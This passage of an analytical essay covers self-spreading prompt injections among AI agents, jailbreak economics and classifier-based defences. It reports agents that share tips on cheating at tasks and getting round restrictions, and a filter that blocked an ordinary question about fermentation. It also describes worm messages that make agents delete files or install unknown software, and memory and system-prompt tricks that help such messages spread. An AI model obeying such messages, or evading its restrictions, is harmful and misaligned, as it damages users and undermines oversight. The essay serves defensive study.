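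Retrieval depended heavily on how the email began. In a test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the attacker's email 77% of the time if the email opened with an encyclopedia's description of Enron, and 20% of the time if it opened with a general greeting. Copying was more reliable once the assistant had retrieved the email. The model copied the prompt and leaked data more than 90% of the time for the first 11 hops from one mailbox to the next. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the assistant retrieved.

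Morris II has practical limits as a way to steal data. It sends the stolen details to the next recipient rather than the attacker, and a user who reads the draft before sending it may notice the strange text. Cohen and colleagues tested it only on an application they had written. Their detector, which flags outputs that closely resemble the input, caught every worm in their tests and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless messages. A year later, *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, a newer open-weight model.

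*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work together inside one application, where often only one agent reads outside documents. In the paper's example, a malicious prompt on a web page hijacks that agent, which passes the prompt to an agent with database access. The second agent adds private records and passes everything to a third, which writes code to send the records out. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, a prompt that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent. The attack worked better overall on GPT-4o than on the older GPT-3.5, partly because GPT-4o copied the prompt more accurately.

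In another experiment, simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, with one agent infected with a malicious prompt at the start. The prompt reached every agent after 4.7 turns on average in a town of 10, and after about 11 in a town of 50.

The infection depended on a flaw in the agents' memory. Before each conversation, an agent recalled three memories, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the prompt an average importance rating of 1.9 out of 10, and the infection died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a line addressed to the rating model, the rating rose to 10 and the infection spread through the town. In the multi-agent application, labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it did little on its own to stop the attack, but combining the labels with a special symbol that separated agents' text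 from users' text stopped every attack Lee and Tiwari tried.

### Agent Smith

In the best-known simulation, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) spread one altered image through up to a million agents. All of them ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model that reads images and text.

Each agent has its own name and personality, an album of up to 10 images and a record of its last three chats. When the album is full, a new image replaces the oldest. In every round, the program randomly makes half the agents questioners and half answerers, and pairs them off. The questioner writes a short plan, retrieves the image from its album that best matches the plan, and asks a question about the image. The answerer replies and saves the image to its own album. An image can therefore pass only from questioner to answerer.

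The attacker alters an image so that an agent will retrieve it regardless of the plan and both agents will then produce a harmful sentence the attacker has chosen. In the experiments, the changes were small, either confined to a thin border or limited in how much they altered each pixel.

Let c be the share of agents carrying the image. Let β be the chance that a carrier passes it to a clean answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. There are half as many pairs as agents, and a pair has a carrier asking and a clean agent answering with probability c(1 − c). The share of carriers therefore changes at the rate

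dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to one and their share, c, grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. So the image spreads if β > 2γ, and the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. If β ≤ 2γ, the image dies out. If carriers misbehave with probability α, the share visibly infected is αc. In some failed attacks with a very thin border, the image kept spreading but α fell, so many carriers did nothing harmful.

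With β = 1 and γ = 0, the solution is

ln[c/(1 − c)] = ln[c₀/(1 − c₀)] + t/2

where c₀ is the share at the start and t the number of rounds. If one agent in a million starts with the image, half will have it after 2 ln(1,000,000), or about 28 rounds. Infecting half of a billion agents would take only 14 more. The equation is slightly too fast, because it lets a newly infected agent spread the image immediately. In the simulation, the agent has to wait for the next round. Counting round by round gives about 34 rounds for a million agents.

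In the simulation of a million agents, the image infected almost all of them within 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes this as the result of planting the image in one agent, but the researchers planted it in 1,024 to save computing time. Starting from one agent would have taken about 17 more rounds, even at the fastest growth the pairing rule allows.

In tests on populations of 256 agents, exploits spread from a single agent. In one set of tests, which used an image with an altered border eight pixels wide, 87% of agents produced the exact harmful sentence in round 16 and 98% did in round 24. A written prompt injection infected no agents. Attacking one new agent directly in each round would have reached only an eighth of the population after 32 rounds.

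Smaller albums slowed the spread because agents lost the image sooner. Cutting the album from ten images to two lowered the share of agents infected in round 16 from 89% to 56%. With room for only one image, the spread would be exactly at the threshold, because the pairing rule would make a carrier equally likely in each round to ask, and pass the image on, or to answer, and replace it with someone else's.

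### What identical agents add to an epidemic

Gu and colleagues assume that every agent can catch the image. As an illustration that goes beyond their paper, suppose that only a share s of the agents is susceptible and the rest ignore it. The number of possible new carriers shrinks, and the equation becomes

dc/dt = βc(s − c)/2 − γc

Early growth now requires sβ > 2γ, and the share of carriers levels off at s − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the image ends up in 75% of agents if all are susceptible and in 25% if half are. It dies out if a quarter or fewer are susceptible. Halving the number of susceptible agents here cuts the final share of carriers by two-thirds because agents that ignore the image also don't pass it on, just as vaccinated people help protect unvaccinated people.

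Running every agent on the same model is therefore more dangerous when an exploit spreads between agents than when each agent meets it separately. Suppose a spreading exploit works on one of two models, but nobody knows which. A fleet that runs only one of them has an even chance of losing 75% of its agents, for an average loss of 37.5%. A fleet split evenly between the two loses 25%. If the exploit doesn't spread, putting the whole fleet on one model makes the loss less predictable but doesn't change the average.

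Gu and colleagues also tested a mixed population, with half the agents running LLaVA and half running another model, InstructBLIP. They built one image to work on both models, and it infected almost all the agents.

### How far do real agents fit the simulation?

Agent Smith depends on agents that save and share images automatically. The software copies the image exactly, so the model never has to decide whether to pass it on. In most text-based attacks, the model has to write the message out again, and it may refuse or change the wording.

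Real agents also don't meet in random pairs. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, they post in topic-based forums and run on different models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Separate forums could slow an outbreak, though one popular post could infect many agents at once. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes a schedule on which agents visit Moltbook about every four hours. If each visit counted as one round, 34 rounds would take nearly six days, long enough for someone to notice and block the image.

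LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. It had some safety training and gave unsafe replies to only about 5% of plain harmful inputs, but no separate filter checked the images or the replies. The agents always chose the most probable token, which removes the randomness that makes an exploit fail on some attempts. The attacker also had the model's weights and 512 records of similar agents chatting. In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, the images rarely worked on models they weren't built on, so a closed model would probably have been a much harder target.

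### Experiments with newer agents

By 2026, researchers had moved from purpose-built simulations to software that people use. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration exploit that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a controlled test of a self-copying attack on unmodified OpenClaw agents, with five models and 2,250 trials. The worm in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) spread between different agent programs, hidden in files that the agents reload.

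*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at which models pass such messages on. In one test, six agents shared a coding project, and one started out infected. A message promoting the supremacy of AI over people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Messages promoting harmless causes, such as whale conservation, spread more widely. When the infected agent could talk to only one other agent, the message usually failed to reach the rest.

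In a second test, agents met in pairs and lost their memory of the conversation afterwards, so a message survived only if an agent saved it to a file. The researchers used a language model to rewrite messages over many generations and kept the versions that spread best. They found messages that made agents carry out four actions:

- create a file advertising a cryptocurrency
- secretly alter how a coding tool labels files
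- delete the user's files
- install software from an unknown source

All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth message, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku.

After the first hop, about half of all attempts infected the next agent. At that rate, the number of infected agents would keep growing if each one met more than two clean agents. The infection rate depended heavily on where an agent saved the message. OpenClaw-style agents have a file that the software adds to their system prompt at the start of every session. Agents that saved the message there infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere, mostly because those agents never mentioned it again.

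Messages about beliefs also changed as agents paraphrased them. One that promoted American dominance became a note about relying on Linux. The most durable messages contained instructions for agents to copy them word for word.

Newer models were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, and even an agent that started with one in its system prompt deleted it and warned the other agent. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku 4.5, although the researchers had developed most of these messages on Haiku. The messages would not have spread in a fleet that ran entirely on Sonnet 4.6, so sharing a model can also protect agents.

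The simplest and most effective defence was a paragraph that Papadopoulos and colleagues added to the system prompt, warning of self-spreading ideas. It stopped the infections, and it also worked against new messages they developed to beat it. In the epidemic equation, the warning lowered β and also raised γ, because warned agents often persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Giving agents a task also helped, because they forgot to pass the message on.

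In other tests, defences reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents, and four defences together cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

AI systems can now find self-replicating prompts too. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models by sending prompts, studying the replies and trying again. In September 2026, the company disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompts that agents in a simulation copied into their own emails and files. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against this kind of copying.

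### Has anything spread outside a laboratory?

There seems to be no confirmed case of a self-replicating prompt spreading widely among different people's agents outside a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible, not that one was circulating on public email systems.

Moltbook offered good conditions for an exploit to spread between agents. Within 72 hours of its launch in January 2026, it claimed 1.5 million registered agents, though Papadopoulos and colleagues put the number that interacted at its peak in the tens of thousands. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* cites a report that identified 506 prompt injections on the site. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined real posts and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had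 been very successful.

The researchers also built a local copy of Moltbook, but their method failed to produce a message that spread there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and agents weakened the message when they reposted it. The only moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash, relied partly on ordinary malware. The message persuaded an agent to run a script, which overwrote the file that feeds the agent's system prompt.

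Agents have influenced one another without an attacker. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes OpenAI agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki, including tips for one another on cheating at tasks and getting around restrictions. Agents can read and add to a shared page without being told to copy anything, so this isn't evidence of a self-replicating prompt.

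An attacker may also have little reason to use a self-replicating prompt where a simpler attack would work. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that any post on Moltbook can reach any agent, so an attacker could flood the site with automated posts. In a coding team whose agents share one computer, hijacking a single agent already gives the attacker access to the machine. Self-replication is most useful for reaching agents that the attacker can't contact directly, such as those inside a company that read messages only from other agents.

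## What does a universal exploit cost, and what is it worth to an attacker?

An attacker who can get what he wants by flooding a website with posts has little reason to build a worm. Whether he looks for a flaw in a shared model also depends on how much the search would cost and what he could gain from the flaw. Most of the cost comes from finding the first working exploit, which can take thousands of failed attempts. Using it again may take only one more message.

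### How many targets does an attacker need?

Suppose an attacker spends F dollars to find an exploit and then tries it on n targets. It works on a share s of them, each success is worth v dollars to him, and each attempt costs him c dollars whether or not it works. He makes a profit if

n(sv − c) > F

Suppose the 10,000 companies run five agents each, which gives the attacker 50,000 targets. Suppose also that the exploit works on 75% of them, each hijacked agent is worth $1 to him, and each attempt costs 10 cents. He would net an average of 65 cents per target, or $32,500 in total. If he spent $14,200 finding the exploit, his profit would be $18,300.

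Now suppose the companies use ten different models in equal numbers, and an exploit for one model fails on the other nine. Each exploit then brings in only $3,250. If an exploit costs $14,200, the attacker would lose money on every model, so he doesn't attack. If it costs $278, he makes $2,972 on each model, and his total profit is reduced by less than a tenth compared with a single shared model.

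The attacker needs F/(sv − c) targets to break even. In this example, that is about 21,800 targets for an exploit that costs $14,200, 428 for one that costs $278 and 90 for one that costs $58. If sv is smaller than c, he loses money on each attempt and can't break even with any number of targets. A shared model therefore matters most when exploits are expensive and each target is worth little. If hijacking one bank's agent were worth $100,000, the attacker would spend $14,200 on that bank alone, whatever model everyone else used.

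For a prompt injection, the n targets are other people's agents. A jailbreaker gains little from a second company's agent, so his n is the number of harmful requests he wants answered, or the number of customers he can sell the answers to. The best available cost estimates, including the $58, $278 and $14,200 used here, come from jailbreak tests. There seems to be no comparable estimate for a prompt injection that works across a fleet of agents.

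### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

The estimates come from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley that published its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself, for example by asking the model to fill the gaps in a document. The others add something to the request, such as a persona, a claim of authority, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

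The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new ones there. If it passed that round too, they ran it on all 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in at least one domain.

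| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, calculated by dividing the total spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by that number shows that the random search cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

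The expert red-teamer's combinations did far better than random ones. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in some domain, so someone with that much experience would usually need only one or two tries. On Gemini, 46% were. The expert's combinations succeeded most in the domains where random ones already did well, which suggests that experience made attacks on known weak points more reliable but did not uncover new ones.

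FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model, and a combination needed to be universal in only one domain to count. The announcement does explain that its prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and that they measure how hard an exploit is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. Someone starting from nothing would also have to collect the techniques and write the program that combines and scores them.

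### Estimating the cost of the first success

A real attacker can stop as soon as he has one jailbreak that works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what he would spend up to that point. He takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than four succeed. He tests the rest on 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% most of the time. The expected cost is

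a × [8 + p(103 − 8)] × (N/W) × R

Here a is the average price of an attempt, p is the share of combinations that pass the first test, N is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per combination and goes through about 50 combinations, so he spends $17.50 before the last factor is applied.

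That factor, R, is 1 if the successful combinations all differ and rises if many are near-copies. It is meant to treat ten versions of one trick as a single weakness. But if an attacker draws at random from the same pool, near-copies don't change the average number of draws needed for a first success. R makes more sense as an adjustment for attackers whose own collection may lack that trick.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
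|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24 per jailbreak found, but in this table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. An attacker who skipped the eight-request test would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok. The order of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same however the team varied its assumptions.

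The $14,200 figure needs the most care because it looks more like a common cap than a separate estimate for Claude or GPT. When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The team then sets W to about 3, because a pool that contained three universal jailbreaks on average would have only a 5% chance of containing none. The result should be the lowest average cost that fits the failed search, and it should differ between models because their prices per attempt differ. Yet it is $14,200 in all 12 cells without a success, and it barely changes with the size of the first test.

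A lucky attacker could also pay much less than average. If three in every 1,000 combinations were universal, he would have about a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100 he tried.

### Jailbreaks that the search could have missed

Three automated evaluators scored every reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a reply counted as a success only if it satisfied all three. The team compared the evaluators' verdicts with human labels on 600 replies. The evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless replies as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes.

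Those misses could push a universal jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If the error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%. In biology, where the evaluators missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, since the same evaluators found ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Filters probably explain more of the resistance in biology than these misses do. Google's and SpaceXAI's services blocked between 81% and 100% of plainly worded biological requests before the model replied.

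Anthropic's service blocked all the plain requests to Fable 5, in every domain. Filters this broad also affect ordinary users. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave says he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and the service switched him to a weaker model because it classified the question as biology. He doubts that developers can be as cautious about cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like the programming work they earn their money from.

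More importantly, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which a program or person studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Examples include GCG and boundary point jailbreaking, an automated method from the UK AI Security Institute that works without access to the model's weights. Timm and colleagues excluded such methods because each search is expensive, but noted that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The $14,200 is therefore the estimated minimum for one simple strategy. An attacker with a better strategy may find a jailbreak for less, or find one where random combinations never would.

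The leaderboard's prices are also becoming outdated, because all four developers have released newer models since July. Grok 4.3 had a security score of 16 in the July tests by F5 Labs (2026), while Grok 4.7 High scored 93 in a newer edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. The company uses a different set of attacks, so its scores can't be converted into dollars, but a search that cost $58 on Grok 4.5 may well cost much more on its successor.

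### The price of an expert's time

Where automated search fails, an attacker can put in hours of work instead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies similarly reports that jailbreak times for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

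At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, that is a rise from $25 to $1,050, which a criminal group could still easily afford. By summer 2026 the best-defended models took longer to break. According to the notes to Gleave's interview, a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Three 40-hour weeks at the same wage would cost $18,000. That happens to be close to FAR.AI's $14,200, but FAR.AI's figure is the cost of blind search, not skilled labour.

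People who break models for a living spent these hours, and a beginner might need many more or never succeed. Gray Swan, the company behind the prompt injection competitions described earlier, ran another public contest in November 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part and sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 of the participants broke at least one model.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributes the improvements to engineering effort. FAR.AI's results for biology also point to engineering effort. Gleave says that developers started with biological safeguards and take about a year to make safeguards reasonably robust. Grok and Gemini resisted biological attacks much better than chemical ones, so their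 developers evidently know how to make jailbreaking harder.

Open-weight models take even less effort to break. Davies's team found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and Gleave says FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading one. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) describes a prefill attack on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests sent on their own, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers began its reply with the same short text every time.

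Attackers can sometimes find a working exploit for free. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain tested.

### What a universal jailbreak saves

A one-off jailbreak may be enough for someone who needs a single answer. In Gray Swan's measurements, a single attempt at a chemical weapons jailbreak succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the lower rate, an attacker would expect one success in about 71 attempts, which is tedious but inexpensive.

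A real project needs many answers. If 50 questions each took 71 attempts, the attacker would send about 3,600 messages, nearly all of them failures that the developer's monitoring could detect. With a universal jailbreak that worked 75% of the time, he would need about 67 messages. The main benefit to him is a much better chance of finishing before someone closes his account, since the saving in API fees is small.

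The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by leading AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks much as security teams grade software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would depend on how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. These factors correspond fairly well to the terms of the break-even formula. Capability raises v, wider scope lets the attacker use the exploit on more requests, and ease of use lowers c. What the attacker spent finding the jailbreak is separate from these factors and stops being relevant once someone publishes the text.

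### Bounties, prizes and resale

Universal jailbreaks seem to have no reliable public price on the criminal market. Developers' rewards are easier to find, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's offer covered a new version of its filters, while OpenAI's was for the first universal jailbreak to get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten biology questions.

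A $25,000 reward can make an honest search worthwhile, but only just. If finding a jailbreak costs $14,200 on average and only the first finder is paid, a researcher needs at least a 57% chance of being first to break even. The researcher may also have to keep the method confidential. For a badly defended model, the problem is how much the developer would have to pay in total. Paying $25,000 for each of the 63 universal jailbreaks that random search found on Grok 4.5 would have cost nearly $1.6 million.

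Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 contests, an average of at least about $53,000 per contest. Participants share the prizes for breaking many models on many tasks, so these figures can't be used to price one universal exploit.

Developers and testers will pay these amounts to learn about a weakness. Its value to a criminal depends on what he can do with it. For example, he could sell access to the jailbroken model.

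Selling access suits an exploit with a high fixed cost. The seller finds the jailbreak once and adds it to each customer's request, so customers need no skill at jailbreaking. They may never see the text, which makes it harder for them to copy, resell or report it. At a hypothetical price of $20 a month, three customers would cover in a month the $58 that FAR.AI spent per jailbreak on Grok 4.5. If the jailbreak cost $14,200, the seller would need 710 customer-months, such as about 237 customers for three months, and would lose the remaining income if the developer blocked the jailbreak before then. The seller also has to pay for the model's replies, which the $58 does not cover.

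### Why an exploit may be worth less than it seems

A jailbreak for a well-defended model is worth less when attackers can use free jailbreaks on weaker models instead. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro will answer a question after a public jailbreak, a secret jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 is worth only the extra quality of Claude's answer. The secret jailbreak may still be worth a lot when the task is too hard for weaker models, as with some cyberattacks.

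Account bans currently raise the cost of each attempt only slightly. Gleave says Anthropic bars people in China from opening Claude accounts, yet everyone he knows there has one, because resellers make bans easy to get around. He suggests requiring a deposit, perhaps $500, before an account can use the newest model. Suppose banned users lose their deposits, and the developer usually catches a jailbreaker after 100 attempts. Each attempt then costs about $5. In the earlier example an attempt brings in only 75 cents on average, so the attack would lose money however many targets there were. A deposit wouldn't stop prompt injections, which don't require an account with the model's developer.

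Repairs limit how long the attacker can profit. Suppose he can reach 1,000 targets a day and earns 65 cents from each. He recovers the cost of a $278 exploit before the end of the first day, but needs 22 days to recover the cost of a $14,200 one. A developer that fixes most exploits within two weeks would therefore make the expensive one unprofitable and hardly affect the cheap one. The attacker can respond by sending messages faster, but a sudden burst of identical messages is easier to notice. Some exploits also keep working after the model they were made for has been replaced, as the old DeepSeek jailbreak did.

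An attacker also has to turn the model's answer into harm. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Gleave describes research from ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking a model trained to refuse maths questions cut the accuracy of its answers by up to 92%. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer models. If that holds generally, developers can't count on jailbreaks making a model's answers less accurate.

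Even a correct answer may be of little use without materials, equipment and practice. But the people with the least expertise may also be the most eager for AI help. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution about Cambridge University research on Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, which had used language models to troubleshoot explosives and trained members of different cells in jailbreaking. He suggests that such groups turn to AI because they are short of experts. They would gain more from a good answer than a trained chemist would, but would be less likely to notice a dangerous mistake.

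## Does sharing one model help the defender as well?

Companies that share a model can also share its repairs. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter or change the weights once and protect all 10,000 companies, starting with their next request. Neither the furniture shop nor the bank has to install anything, or even know there was a problem.

The main advantage is speed. Suppose an exploit works on every company's agent, and each day the attacker reaches 5% of the companies that are still vulnerable. If the developer repairs the model for everyone after two days, he will have hijacked about 10% of them. Now suppose that each company runs its own copy and repairs it at a random time, after 30 days on average. If a is the daily rate of attack and r the daily rate of repair, the share of companies he reaches in time is

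a/(a + r) = 0.05/(0.05 + 1/30) = 60%

The exploit is no better in the second case. It hijacks six times as many companies because they make their repairs separately and slowly.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The quickest central repair is usually a filter, since the developer can change it without retraining the model itself. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds such filters:

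1. Write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
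4. Train two classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of harmless text. One reads the user's request and the other reads the model's reply.

After each token of a reply, the second classifier estimates the chance that the complete reply will be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a set threshold. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

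Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

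Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Of these, 86% worked on Claude with its safety training alone and 4.4% worked once the classifiers were in place. The classifiers raised the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, too small a rise to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

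In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break the classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got through all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers, which it left unchanged all week. Real attackers would have more than a week, but they would lack the automated grader that told participants whether an answer was good enough.

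### A filter that reads the model's activations

Adding nearly a quarter to the compute for every request is a lot when only a tiny share of users are attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced this overhead by checking most conversations only lightly.

The first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway as it reads and writes. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probe's score is

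z = w·h + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system uses a running average of the scores, so one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

When the average score is high, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic. The second classifier reads the request and reply together, whereas the original system judged them separately. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. A false alarm from the probe uses a little more computing but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

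The table compares the original design with three successors. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
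| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is real, but two of the headline comparisons use baselines that make the improvement look larger. The paper's summary says the final system uses 40 times less compute, but this is relative to the row in the table that uses the most. Compared with the original design, it uses about 29 times less. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4 and that refusals dropped by 87%. That drop is measured from the 0.38% refusal rate in the 2025 paper. Compared with the original design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

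The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. If the final system were as easy to break as the original, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attacking teams also faced different Claude models, and some had different questions and rewards.

In 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Participants in the reward programme didn't find one for the system in the third row either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. These filters make a universal jailbreak harder and slower to find, which gives the developer more time to notice the search.

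### Rapid response

A developer that has seen a jailbreak needs to block more than that exact text, because the attacker will change a few words and try again. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter can learn to recognise a whole family of jailbreaks from one example.

The researchers used six published jailbreak methods, including Crescendo and Skeleton Key. For each method, they took one successful attack and had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of it aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless messages, and set its threshold so it would refuse about as often as before. Averaged over three models, the share of new attacks that succeeded fell by a factor of more than 240.

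An attacker would not keep using the same method unchanged, so the researchers also tested variants that the filter had never seen. The variants' success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from training the filter on the imitations. When it trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, the original methods and the variants succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations. Simple text-matching rules worked well against the original methods but much worse against the variants.

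A shared model makes this kind of defence stronger, because the developer can use an example from an attack on one customer to protect the rest. Suppose a developer's monitoring notices only 1% of successful attacks. If an attacker hijacks 300 companies' agents with one exploit, the developer has a 95% chance of noticing at least once, and can then protect every customer. If those companies ran their own copies with equally poor monitoring, about three would notice, and the others would be no safer unless those three warned them.

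Peng and colleagues point out that the approach fails if a single answer can do great harm, because the repair comes after the first successful attack. It also depends on someone noticing that attack. The researchers chose the variants in advance, so the tests don't show how well the filter would work against attackers who had studied it and were trying to evade it.

### When the shared filter is the problem

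When a commercial service protects every product with the same filter, one error in the filtering system can weaken the protection of all of them at once. Such an error occurred during the test of Anthropic's prototype. One participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies. A programming error had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

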